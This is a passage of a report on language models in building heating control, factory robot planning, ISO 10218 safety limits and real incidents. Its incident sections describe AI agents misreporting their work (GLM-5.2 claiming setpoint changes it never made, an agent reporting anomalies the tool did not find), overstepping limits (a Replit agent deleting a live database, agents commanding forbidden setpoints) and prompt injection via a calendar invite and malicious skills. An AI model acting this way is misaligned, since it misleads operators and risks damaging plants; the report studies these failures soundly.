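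Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Each zone has a fan unit with four speeds, counting off, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible combinations every five minutes. A reinforcement learner has to try many of these to find out which work, and most are poor. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on records of how the real building had run. For each zone it lists the speeds that would be reasonable in the current conditions, and the reinforcement learner chooses from that list:

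$$a_t = \arg\max_{a\,\in\,\tilde{A}(s_t)} Q(s_t, a)$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the building's current state, *Ã* is the set of combinations the language model allows, and *Q* is the learner's estimate of each combination's long-term value. On a typical day the language model allowed about 18% of the combinations. The table gives the results in the simulator, where a standard formula predicts the share of people who would be dissatisfied with the temperature.

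| Controller | Predicted dissatisfied | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 27.7% | 134 kWh |
| Qwen2.5 72B alone | 15.6% | 157 kWh |
| Best reinforcement learner for comfort, alone | 12.0% | 157 kWh |
| Llama 3 8B narrowing the learner's choices | 7.3% | 141 kWh |

On its own, the small model used the least energy, but only by leaving people uncomfortable. Even a model nine times larger kept people less comfortable than the reinforcement learner did.

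A simple test suggests that narrowing the choices is useful in itself. The researchers had a program choose fan speeds at random, first from all combinations and then only from those the language model allowed. The restriction cut energy use by 22% and lowered predicted dissatisfaction from 26.5% to 20.1%, before any reinforcement learning.

However, the study doesn't compare the combined design with an ordinary thermostat or fixed schedule, so it doesn't show that the design beats what most offices already have. The models that controlled the building alone apparently lacked the extra training on its records, which gives the combined design an advantage in the comparison. Those records cover only 16 days in August. A list based on past operation could also exclude a good setting because the operators never used it.

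A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used a language model as a selector. Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, simulated a house with a heat pump and four reinforcement-learning controllers. Every five minutes each controller proposes an action, and the language model picks one or blends two. If its answer is invalid twice in a row, the best of the four controllers takes over. The system scores each action *a* with

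$$R = w_1\,e^{-|T_{\text{in}} - T_{\text{set}}|} \;-\; w_2\,\frac{p}{p_{\max}}\,|a|$$

The first term is largest when the indoor temperature matches the setpoint. The second penalises running the heat pump hard when the electricity price *p* is high, and the weights *w* set the balance between comfort and cost.

Over ten simulated days, GPT-4.1 picked one controller at each step and averaged 232.7 a day on a score that combines comfort and cost. The best controller alone averaged 221.4. GPT-4.1's score was 5.1% higher, but this doesn't mean the energy bill was 5.1% lower. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 208 and 205, which is worse than the best controller alone. GPT-4.1 cost about 55 cents a day, or $200 a year for one house, which could easily exceed the saving.

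Demirel and colleagues also left out the most revealing comparison, which is between GPT-4.1 and a one-line program that picks the highest-scoring proposal. Such a program is possible because the prompt already contains the score that each proposal would earn in the next step. Unless GPT-4.1 beats that program, there is little reason to pay for it.

Language models can also help design a building's controller before the heating is switched on. As with generated PLC code, the controller then runs without them. *AutoControl* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one language model a standard digital description of a building's equipment. A second model writes the code for a PI controller (PID without the derivative term), and an ordinary optimisation program tunes its gains. In three simulated buildings, the controllers kept the temperature within 0.32 °C of the target on average over a week.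 The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.77 °C, so some deviations were much larger.

### 104 days without a language model

Model predictive control sets a high standard for these designs. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes how Zanetti, Blum and colleagues ran it for 104 days between 2020 and 2025 on two floors of a large office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Unlike GPT-4 in Yokohama, the controller wrote its settings directly to the BMS. It used weather forecasts and a mathematical model of the building to plan 24 hours ahead, for example by cooling the building before electricity became expensive.

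In the first 31 days, the controller used about 40% less energy than the building's normal controls. This baseline was weak too, since the fans ran at nearly constant speed all year with no schedule for empty hours. The building's staff then improved the normal controls, partly because of what they had learned from the trial. In the next 46 days, when the controller aimed to reduce costs under changing electricity prices, it saved an estimated 61% of annual costs and 45% of energy. (In the paper's abstract, the 45% is instead the result of the energy-saving tests.) This is stronger evidence than Yokohama's 48% because the saving was against better controls and the trial covered every season.

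The first version took 239 person-days of work, more than a year for one engineer, and two later upgrades took another 115. Much of that time went on finding and connecting data. GPT-4 needed no mathematical model of the building in Yokohama, so the best argument for using language models in heating and cooling may be that they take little work to set up, even if they control the building less well.

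Zanetti and colleagues suggest combining the two by having language-model agents do the setup. The agents would read equipment lists and drawings, build the mathematical model, test it in simulation and then watch for problems. They warn that a subtly wrong setpoint could damage equipment or cause a safety incident before anyone intervened. An agent supervising the others would be prone to the same mistakes, like the language-model judge in the acetone-plant simulation.

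Unusual events would be a good test for such agents. During a nearby wildfire, the Berkeley building's operators closed the outside-air dampers, but the controller kept planning as if it could still use outside air. The researchers had to add a wildfire mode that set the available outside air to zero. A language model could perhaps have read the operators' notice and proposed this change, though a simple "dampers closed" switch could also have worked if someone had thought to add it beforehand.

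### Which program writes the setpoint?

An owner buying "AI" for a building needs to know which program changes the settings. *Enhancing Building Services Management System with AI and Semantic Model* (Hou, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built for the Hong Kong government department that looks after more than 8,000 buildings. The language model in this system doesn't change the settings. Staff type a question about a chiller's efficiency, for example, and language-model agents find the data and draw a graph. If someone asks how much cooling a building will need, an agent runs a separate forecasting program called XGBoost, and engineers use the forecast to decide which chillers to run.

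The department tried the assistant on one office building with 1,565 sensors. Setting up a cooling forecast took days instead of months, but the forecast was less accurate than one built by hand, explaining 82% of the variation in demand instead of 89%. The published root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible, so the labels may be swapped. Hou and colleagues don't report any measured energy saving.

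Carrier, an American maker of heating and cooling equipment, is running a much larger pilot. Ed Carney, a senior sales manager for Carrier's Abound platform, said in a conference talk that an unnamed medical company was using the platform in more than 2,100 clinics (Facilities Dive, 2026). He said the medical company's monthly energy costs had fallen by about 6.5% and that it had solved 78% of heating and cooling problems without sending a technician.

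Abound predicts equipment problems using pattern recognition and past data, which doesn't require a language model, then gives maintenance staff recommendations in plain language. Carney doesn't say whether a language model writes those recommendations, or whether the software changes any setpoints itself. Carney stressed human intervention and described AI as "a tool in the toolbox", which suggests mainly advisory use.

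BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that Trane bought in 2025, first sold software that uses deep learning to forecast a building's temperatures and adjust its equipment automatically. It later added ARIA, a language-model assistant for building staff. Volent and Vangilder's *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings* describes a trial in which reinforcement learning cut cooling energy by about 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings compared with Trane's existing controls. Neither that trial nor the savings from BrainBox AI's original product are evidence that ARIA saves energy.

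Johnson Controls and Siemens also sell building-management software with AI features. A buyer can ask either company whether the setpoints would still change automatically if the language model were switched off. If they would, another algorithm is controlling them, and any savings probably come from that algorithm.

### Could a mild winter explain a 6.5% saving?

Weather could easily explain Carney's 6.5% fall in cost. Facilities Dive gives no baseline period and no correction for weather. In the Yokohama office, each 1 °C rise in outdoor temperature cut daily electricity use by 6.35 kWh, about 8% of the baseline. If the second period was less than 1 °C warmer than the first, the difference could therefore look like a 6.5% saving on heating.

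Heating is only part of a clinic's energy bill, so the effect on the whole bill is smaller. Suppose a clinic spent $10,000 on energy last January, half of it on heating. The average temperature was 21 °C inside and 5 °C outside, a gap of 16 °C. This January the outdoor average is 7 °C, so the gap is 14 °C. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the gap, so heating costs fall by an eighth, or $625. The table compares this with two other changes unrelated to software.

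| What changed since last January | New bill | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor average rose from 5 to 7 °C | $9,375 | 6.3% |
| Opening hours fell from 60 to 55 a week, with 80% of the bill depending on them | $9,333 | 6.7% |
| Energy price fell from 20 to 18.7 cents per kWh | $9,350 | 6.5% |

An adjusted baseline removes these effects. An analyst uses past bills to work out how the clinic's costs depend on weather, opening hours and prices, and then calculates what this month would have cost under the old controls:

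$$\text{saving} = \text{expected cost in this month's conditions} - \text{actual cost}$$

The expected bill for the milder January is $9,375, so if the actual bill is $9,350, the software has saved $25, or about 0.3%. Colder weather can cause the opposite error. In a January 2 °C colder than the last one, the expected bill would be $10,625. Software that really saved 6.5% would reduce this to $9,934, which looks like a saving of less than 1% compared with last January's bill.

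With 2,100 clinics, local oddities such as one clinic closing for repairs cancel out, but a mild winter or a price cut that affects most of them does not. The same problem arose in the Berkeley building's 2025 summer tests, where the controller used less energy than the baseline and Zanetti and colleagues give milder weather as the first reason.

Alternating between the old and new controls is a better method. The Berkeley team did this week by week in 2020. A Californian pilot called CalNEXT did it too, then adjusted the results to typical weather. The pilot tested software that controls the airflow to small zones according to whether anyone is there. Volent and Vangilder, who report the results, don't describe the software as using a language model. They report savings of 38% in a university building and 9% in a small office, although their kilowatt-hour figures for the university building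 give 36%. The difference between the two buildings is a good reason not to apply one site's percentage to another.

Carrier's 6.5% may still be real. The figure is modest, and Carney said the customer was already getting as much as it could from its existing controls. A pilot of this size could show whether it is real if Carrier gave the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinics first and to the rest six months later, since weather and prices would affect both groups alike. To measure what a language model adds, Carrier would need a third group using the same software without the plain-language advice.

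## Do factory robots take their plans from language models?

Some factory robots take their plans from language models in trials, but there is no well-documented case in routine production. The strongest evidence comes from a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success. One AI model planned the work and another moved the robot's arms and hands. General language models can now also move robots directly, though they still fail often. If a plan is wrong, the safety functions that ISO 10218 requires can limit how fast the robot moves and how hard it hits someone, but they can't detect that it is carrying the wrong part.

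### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a worker tells a robot to fill a tray with brackets for the next ten cars. A planning model turns this into short steps, such as finding the right bin, picking up a left-hand bracket, placing it in slot 1 and checking that it is there. A skill then carries out each step. The skill may be a movement that an engineer programmed or a learned policy, which is a neural network that works out the movement from camera images. Motor controllers receive the resulting positions and run a control loop for each joint, typically about a thousand times a second. Separate safety functions monitor the robot and stop it if it breaks a limit on speed, force or distance from people.

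SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoid robots use one AI model for planning and another for movement. An embodied reasoning model, essentially a language model that also takes in images, writes the plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each step into low-level commands. Developers build many VLAs by training language models on recordings of robots until they output movements. Safety checks are easier to apply to the plan, which a person or a program can read before the robot moves, than to the VLA's output, which is a stream of numbers too rapid for anyone to review one by one.

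Checking a proposed step against what the robot can do goes back to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. It multiplied a language model's score for each possible step by an estimate of the robot's chance of completing that step from its current position. This ruled out steps that sounded sensible but couldn't work, though it could still allow dangerous steps that the robot was able to complete.

The planning model may also judge when a step has finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planner identified these moments with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is good enough to confirm that a bracket has reached its tray. But a gripper moving at 250 millimetres a second travels 24 centimetres in 0.96 seconds, so another system has to stop it before it hits a hand.

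### Brackets at Mercedes

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the vision-language-action model of that name on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable. Its trial at Mercedes plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, used Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. The robot took loose metal brackets from a bulk bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), a Gemini Robotics embodied reasoning model managed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

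These were working production lines, so the trial counts as a pilot. However, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to between about 95% and 97%.

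Press accounts of the trial don't define a success, which could be one bracket in the right place or one complete tray. If the 96% success rate is per bracket, the robot would fail on about 20 of 500 brackets, and only about two in three ten-bracket trays would be free of errors. It would then need a person nearby for much of the shift. If the rate is per ten-bracket tray, the robot gets about 99.6% of individual brackets right and would fail on about two of 500. The accounts say the robot worked autonomously but don't mention whether anyone stood by to pick up dropped parts, or whether a rescued attempt still counted as a success.

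The robot also needed further training to do this. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of training had greatly improved performance and that it dropped only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is quick, but a factory that often changes its parts would need to know whether each change requires more training.

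Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks outside the factory. These are some of the success rates that 智东西 lists:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging cup down and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
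| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The improvement is large, but results vary too much between tasks for the 96% for brackets to represent factory work in general. Loose brackets are rigid and similar to one another. A cable or a rubber seal bends like the trousers, so it would probably be harder.

### General language models at the controls

Other researchers connect an ordinary language model to a robot and let it control the movements. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee set up GPT-6 Astra with a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes in September. After five attempts, the model produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph.

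Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a more systematic test. It gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Artificial Analysis reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored episodes. Even if the episodes were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. Because the robot was simulated, nobody had to stand by, and a dropped load or a fall did no damage.

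The robotics company XDOF tested the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. People labelled the missed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by earlier models.

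These scores depend heavily on how the model connects to the robot. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. This supports the two-layer design, but choosing from a menu of preset movements isn't enough. Unlike a learned controller, a preset movement can't adapt if the object is 2 centimetres to the left. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several methods on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 25% of attempts on the simpler test when it picked preset movements from text descriptions. When it steered the robot using camera images, it reached 90% on a harder test, against 30% for conventional control software.

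Progress has been very fast since the summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. Their share took a year to grow from 17% to 25%, then reached 43% only three months later. General language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The separation between a planner and a VLA may therefore be temporary.

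Speed and cost are still obstacles in a factory. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT site, points to the delay between commands and warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robot systems. Toropov had to adjust the set-up for the delay and paid about $5 per episode. If placing one bracket took one episode, 500 brackets would cost $2,500. Prices will fall, but they would have to fall a long way before this kind of control could compete with a conventional robot that repeats a fixed program.

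### Plans for larger use

Siemens made announcements in November 2026 about goal-based automation and an adaptive production cell. In goal-based automation, people specify the result they want and software works out the steps. That software doesn't have to be a language model. Since the early 1970s, programs have planned robots' actions by searching through a list of permitted steps, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it has. For a cell with a few dozen known operations, this kind of search may be better than a language model because it uses only steps on the list. A buyer should find out which kind of planner a cell uses, and whether a person approves a new plan before it runs.

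The largest published plan for robots like the one at Mercedes is for warehouses. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials, so it is not yet evidence of routine use.

### Do planners refuse dangerous instructions?

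In tests, the newest models refuse most dangerous instructions that are disguised as ordinary requests. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred such prompts for robots, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. The company's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of them, and the older planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. 凤凰网科技 points out that the 99.5% figure does not belong to Gemini Robotics 2.5. If the planner for the robots at Mercedes was ER 2, the relevant score is 82%.

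Earlier results were much worse. In SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 simulated household tasks first published in December 2024, the most cautious agent rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that every model they tested approved taking away a person's mobility aid. Those models are now old, and the gap between ER 2 and Argon suggests that models have quickly become better at refusing hazardous tasks.

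Refusal tests mostly measure whether a model recognises a danger that is evident from the prompt or the scene. A high score is less useful in a factory than it seems, because most dangerous instructions there will sound harmless. For example, "Put the casting on the bench" is safe if the casting is cold, but following it could burn someone if the casting left the furnace two minutes ago. A planner without a temperature reading has no information that would lead it to refuse.

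As another protection, Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid nearby hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the robot still failed to finish safely. The adjustment helps the robot avoid hazards, but it is part of the system that makes the movements, and a safety function has to work even when that system goes wrong.

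### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell with its gripper, workpieces and guards. The 2025 edition, which replaced one from 2011, states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how dependable they must be. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and includes the rules for robots that share a space with people, previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. A later section covers European machinery law, which determines how much legal weight the standard has.

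One of those rules keeps a moving robot at a distance from people. Scanners measure the gap, and the robot must slow down or stop before someone can reach it. In simplified form, the smallest permitted gap is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + C$$

Here *v<sub>h</sub>* is the person's walking speed, which the specification sets at 1.6 metres a second unless the system measures it. The safety system takes *t<sub>r</sub>* to react and the robot takes *t<sub>s</sub>* to stop. The robot moves at speed *v<sub>r</sub>* and travels *d<sub>s</sub>* while braking. The margin *C* allows for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

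For example, a robot might move at 1 metre a second, with a safety system that reacts in 0.1 seconds, and stop 0.3 seconds later after travelling another 15 centimetres. With a margin of 20 centimetres, the gap between the robot and a person must be at least 1.09 metres. If the robot had to wait 2 seconds for a language model to trigger the stop, the gap would have to be about 6 metres. Few factories have that much room around every robot.

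Another rule allows contact but limits the force. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot may press on a person's hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The integrator has to measure the forces with the actual gripper and workpiece. The rule also limits pressure, since a force that is tolerable from a padded gripper can cut when applied through the edge of a metal sheet.

These limits hold whatever the planner's output is because the safety functions don't use it. They compare measured speed, position or force with fixed values, and they cut power to the motors or apply the brakes when the robot exceeds one. If the planner commands 3 metres a second and the limit is 1, the robot will stop. As with an optimizer's limits, the planner must not be able to change these settings.

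Cutting the power is also less safe for a robot that balances on two legs, because it may fall on someone. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance.

### A safe movement in the wrong plan

A robot can respect every limit on speed, force and distance and still cause an accident. The table shows some invented examples.

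| Error in the plan | Effect of the speed, force and distance limits | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards a worker | The robot slows or stops | These limits are the check |
| A weaker bracket goes into a car seat | None | A camera or barcode reader compares the part with the order |
| The robot puts a 300 °C casting on a packing bench | They soften a collision but don't prevent a burn | A temperature sensor blocks the release |
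| A clamp opens before the gripper holds the part | They don't stop the part from falling | The clamp stays shut until a sensor confirms the grip |

An ordinary PLC can run the last three checks without AI, but thinking of them beforehand is difficult. Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers hazards such as hot or heavy workpieces by requiring the integrator to assess the risks of the whole application. That assessment starts from a description of what the robot will do. With a fixed program, the integrator can list every part, position and step. The main attraction of a language model is that it can combine the same skills in new orders, including orders that nobody assessed.

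An integrator can safely recover most of the flexibility by assessing individual skills instead of complete sequences. Each skill has its own conditions, and the controller starts it only if they are met. Ten skills allow 10,000 possible four-step sequences, which is too many to review, but ten sets of conditions are manageable. Some dangers still arise only from combinations. Picking up a solvent-soaked cloth and placing a cloth on a heater may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together, so the second skill needs a condition about what the cloth has touched. If no sensor can supply that information, it is safest to leave one of the two skills off the list.

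## What has gone wrong in real plants and buildings?

A broad search in late 2026 found no confirmed injury or major loss in which a language model's control error played a part. It did find mistakes that engineers caught at their desks, agents that reported changes they had never made to a test plant, and lights that stayed off in a private home. The search covered web pages, news, trade press, research papers, a few practitioners' accounts, and entries from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It could easily have missed a case, because it reached the last two sources only through general search engines and excluded regulators' files, accident investigators' reports and vendors' security advisories.

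### Robots, hackers and a deleted database

Several entries in the two collections look like the failures in question but aren't.

| When and where | What happened | Language model's role |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021, Tesla factory, Texas | A robot injured an engineer | None named |
| November 2023, produce distribution centre, South Korea | A robot crushed a man to death | None named |
| Reported May 2025, factory in China | A humanoid robot thrashed about and damaged property | None named |
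| July 2025, Replit, a software development platform | A coding agent reportedly deleted a live database | Direct, but not in a plant |
| Reported August 2026, US energy, water and manufacturing sites | Attackers targeted Siemens PLCs | AI wrote some of the attackers' scripts |
| Reported September 2026, laboratory of the security company Forescout | A security test accidentally destroyed industrial hardware | Claude helped researchers adapt an attack |

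The robot at Tesla's Texas factory injured the engineer during maintenance, after someone had mistakenly left it switched on. That can happen with any industrial robot. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) counts it as an AI incident because the robot was "likely AI-enabled or automated", but an automated robot doesn't necessarily use AI. The AI Incident Database's entry on the accident includes an allegation that Tesla deployed an AI system, but doesn't identify one.

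In the Korean case, the robot failed to distinguish the man from the boxes it was handling, which points to a sensing fault. The AI Incident Database's *Stacking robot fatally crushes employee in South Korea* lists the developer of the supposed AI system as unknown. The OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) infers that AI was involved from the humanoid's "unexpected aggressive behavior", but a badly tuned control loop can also make a robot's arms swing violently.

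The OECD labels its summaries of these cases as AI-generated, which may be part of the problem. An MIT tracker also uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause and severity. A headline writer's loose use of "AI" can therefore end up in a database and then in statistics without anyone finding out what controlled the robot.

The attacks covered in the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) are misuse rather than control errors, because the scripts did what the attackers wanted. Most attacks on industry don't need AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky counted roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, most of them ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware.

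The Forescout test comes closest to a case of a language model's work causing physical damage, since real hardware broke by accident. But the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) reports that the researchers were adapting an attack from one PLC model to another and had to guide Claude heavily. The test is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an engineer asks a language model for a pump program.

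The Replit case is the only one in the table where a language model's own mistake did the damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants*, the agent had permission to change a live system and reportedly did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. An agent with the same permissions on a plant network could presumably make a similar mistake.

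### A year of trying AI on real buildings

Practitioners' accounts give a better idea of everyday errors. *We Tried Using AI for Real Building Work* (2026) summarises a February session at AHR Expo, a heating and cooling trade show. The speakers were Brad White of the engineering firm SES Consulting and Jacob Fenley of the controls supplier Cochrane Supply, who had spent a year testing AI tools on real building data.

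White first gave ChatGPT some past recommissioning studies, which look for ways to make an existing building run better, and asked it about another building. It found 80% of the measures his own team would have found. He then asked it to read a motor's specifications from a photo of its nameplate, which seemed an easier task, but most of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT gave a fan horsepower that no manufacturer sells as a standard size, and it took compressor data from suppliers' catalogues instead of the photo. When White challenged the answers, it gave a long explanation but did not correct them. It also listed fictional equipment when he asked it to read equipment schedules from PDFs.

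Google's Gemini read the same nameplate accurately. It also extracted a 50-row fan schedule without errors on the first try. It responded to handwritten notes on a drawing with a question about which codes stood for variable-speed drives, then used the answer to update the whole dataset. White also used it to turn a 40-page study of a recreation centre into a diagram linking each piece of equipment to the energy savings proposed for it. The diagram missed some measures, but the alternative was to have a junior engineer spend two days reading.

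The summary doesn't give the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini or the number of errors, so it can't reliably show which product is better today. It also doesn't mention any errors reaching a controller. An engineer would notice the impossible horsepower but might miss a plausible wrong figure. If ChatGPT had answered 10 horsepower for a 7.5-horsepower motor, both standard sizes, someone might have entered that figure in the motor's drive. The overload protection would then allow too much current, and the motor could burn out months later.

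Other practitioners report only good results. In *AI Agentic Engineering* (2026), a thread on a forum for users of machining software, one member recommends giving Claude Code an ABB robot's backup files and promises a "crazy accurate breakdown of your process" if the variables have good names. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but Schneider's account of how engineers spend their working time also supports using models to explain existing code.

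### Changes that never happened

The best-documented errors on real equipment come from a research plant in Daejeon, South Korea. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a system that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The system uses commercial equipment controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it every day. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. This counts as a demonstration because the institute built the plant for research.

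In one run, the model GLM-5.2 had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C. It issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its messages during that time reported five setpoint changes, four of them with a value supposedly read back from the controller. Twice it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who believed those messages might have sent someone to look for a fault in the controller. The chamber didn't reach its target, though it had started unusually warm, and the test caused no reported damage. False reports of this kind appeared in at least four of the 14 runs.

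This error also occurs outside tests. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* found that about a quarter of requests to turn on the lights had no effect, and that Gemini often wrongly reported success. One reviewer's home is a small sample. The result there was a dark room, but the same false report about a heater that keeps pipes from freezing would be more expensive.

A model can also report the result of an analysis that never ran properly. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) examines records of industrial AI agents in a test environment. In one, the agents were asked to look for anomalies in the cooling-water flow of Chiller 6. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the final answer reported that "anomalies were detected". Anyone who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. In a real plant, this kind of error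 could lead a maintenance crew to spend a day on a healthy chiller or, worse, to miss a real fault.

### Old readings, invented names and the wrong machine

We found no clear field case of a model treating a stale reading as current, and the nearest evidence again comes from the Daejeon tests. In each GLM-5.2 run, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims had no support in the readings and messages from the same turn. Many were statements about the plant in turns when the agent hadn't read it. Some of these claims may have been true, because values from earlier turns also counted as unsupported. But when a plant's temperature is changing, a value from ten minutes ago can be as misleading as an invented one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant in every turn, made far fewer unsupported claims (4% to 19%).

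Joo and Kim also tried putting current readings into every prompt and asking the model again when it answered without using a tool. The unsupported share was 31% to 38%, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs, although the new runs were shorter. Current readings help only if the sensor works, and in the simulated mixing unit of *From Detection to Action*, agents recovered from a sensor fault in 33% of attempts.

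Invented names are more common than invented values but easier to catch. The software company CODESYS lists guessed function formats and invented library items among the most common errors in generated PLC code, and a compiler rejects most of these. In the Daejeon researchers' tests on recorded data, a small Qwen model twice looked up a non-existent entry in the plant's description and then returned no answer, which was inconvenient but harmless. An invented value attached to a real name is much more dangerous because a compiler can't detect that a motor's rating is wrong.

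The catalogue figures in White's test were presumably right for some compressor, but not the one in the photo. *Can ChatGPT Be Used For Control System Programming?* describes a similar error in an early test. When asked for code for Rockwell's Studio 5000 software, ChatGPT used the address style of an older family of controllers. The engineering software would probably reject those addresses, but it wouldn't flag the incorrect compressor data.

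In the live runs at Daejeon, the agents often chose real equipment that they weren't allowed to control. Ordinary software checked every command and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, including 11 for the chilled water. These attempts were understandable, because the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, and nobody had told the agents which setpoint they could use, so they had to learn it from the refusals. Without that software, the refused commands would have gone straight to a plant that other people were using.

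### Hostile text

A language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so it can follow a command that someone has written into a maintenance log or an email. In 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this in a Tel Aviv apartment, where text in a calendar invitation led Google's Gemini assistant to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler. The researchers staged the attack and told Google beforehand. With building equipment, this kind of attack has appeared only in tests.

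Related attacks have done harm in office computing. Fenley described OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can download "skills", packages that tell it how to carry out tasks. Attackers planted malicious code in some skills, and users lost access keys and private documents. Fenley told building engineers about this because major vendors in their industry are adopting the same way of connecting agents to data.

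### Why so few cases prove so little

Few language models have yet run plants or buildings unattended, so they have had little opportunity to cause accidents on their own. Most of the products described so far only give advice or write code for someone to load. In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a building system that it had tested at Nvidia's headquarters. The company's technology chief said that humans would run it for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

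Simple arithmetic shows how much experience a good safety record needs. If serious accidents happen at random at an average rate *λ* per system per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* system-years is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

The chance of seeing no accidents in *T* building-years falls to 5% when the accident rate *λ* is about 3/*T*. If 100 buildings let a language model choose setpoints for a year without a serious accident, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 accidents per 100 buildings a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 1,000 buildings a year would take about 3,000 building-years without an accident, and even that assumes every accident would become public and the models stay the same.

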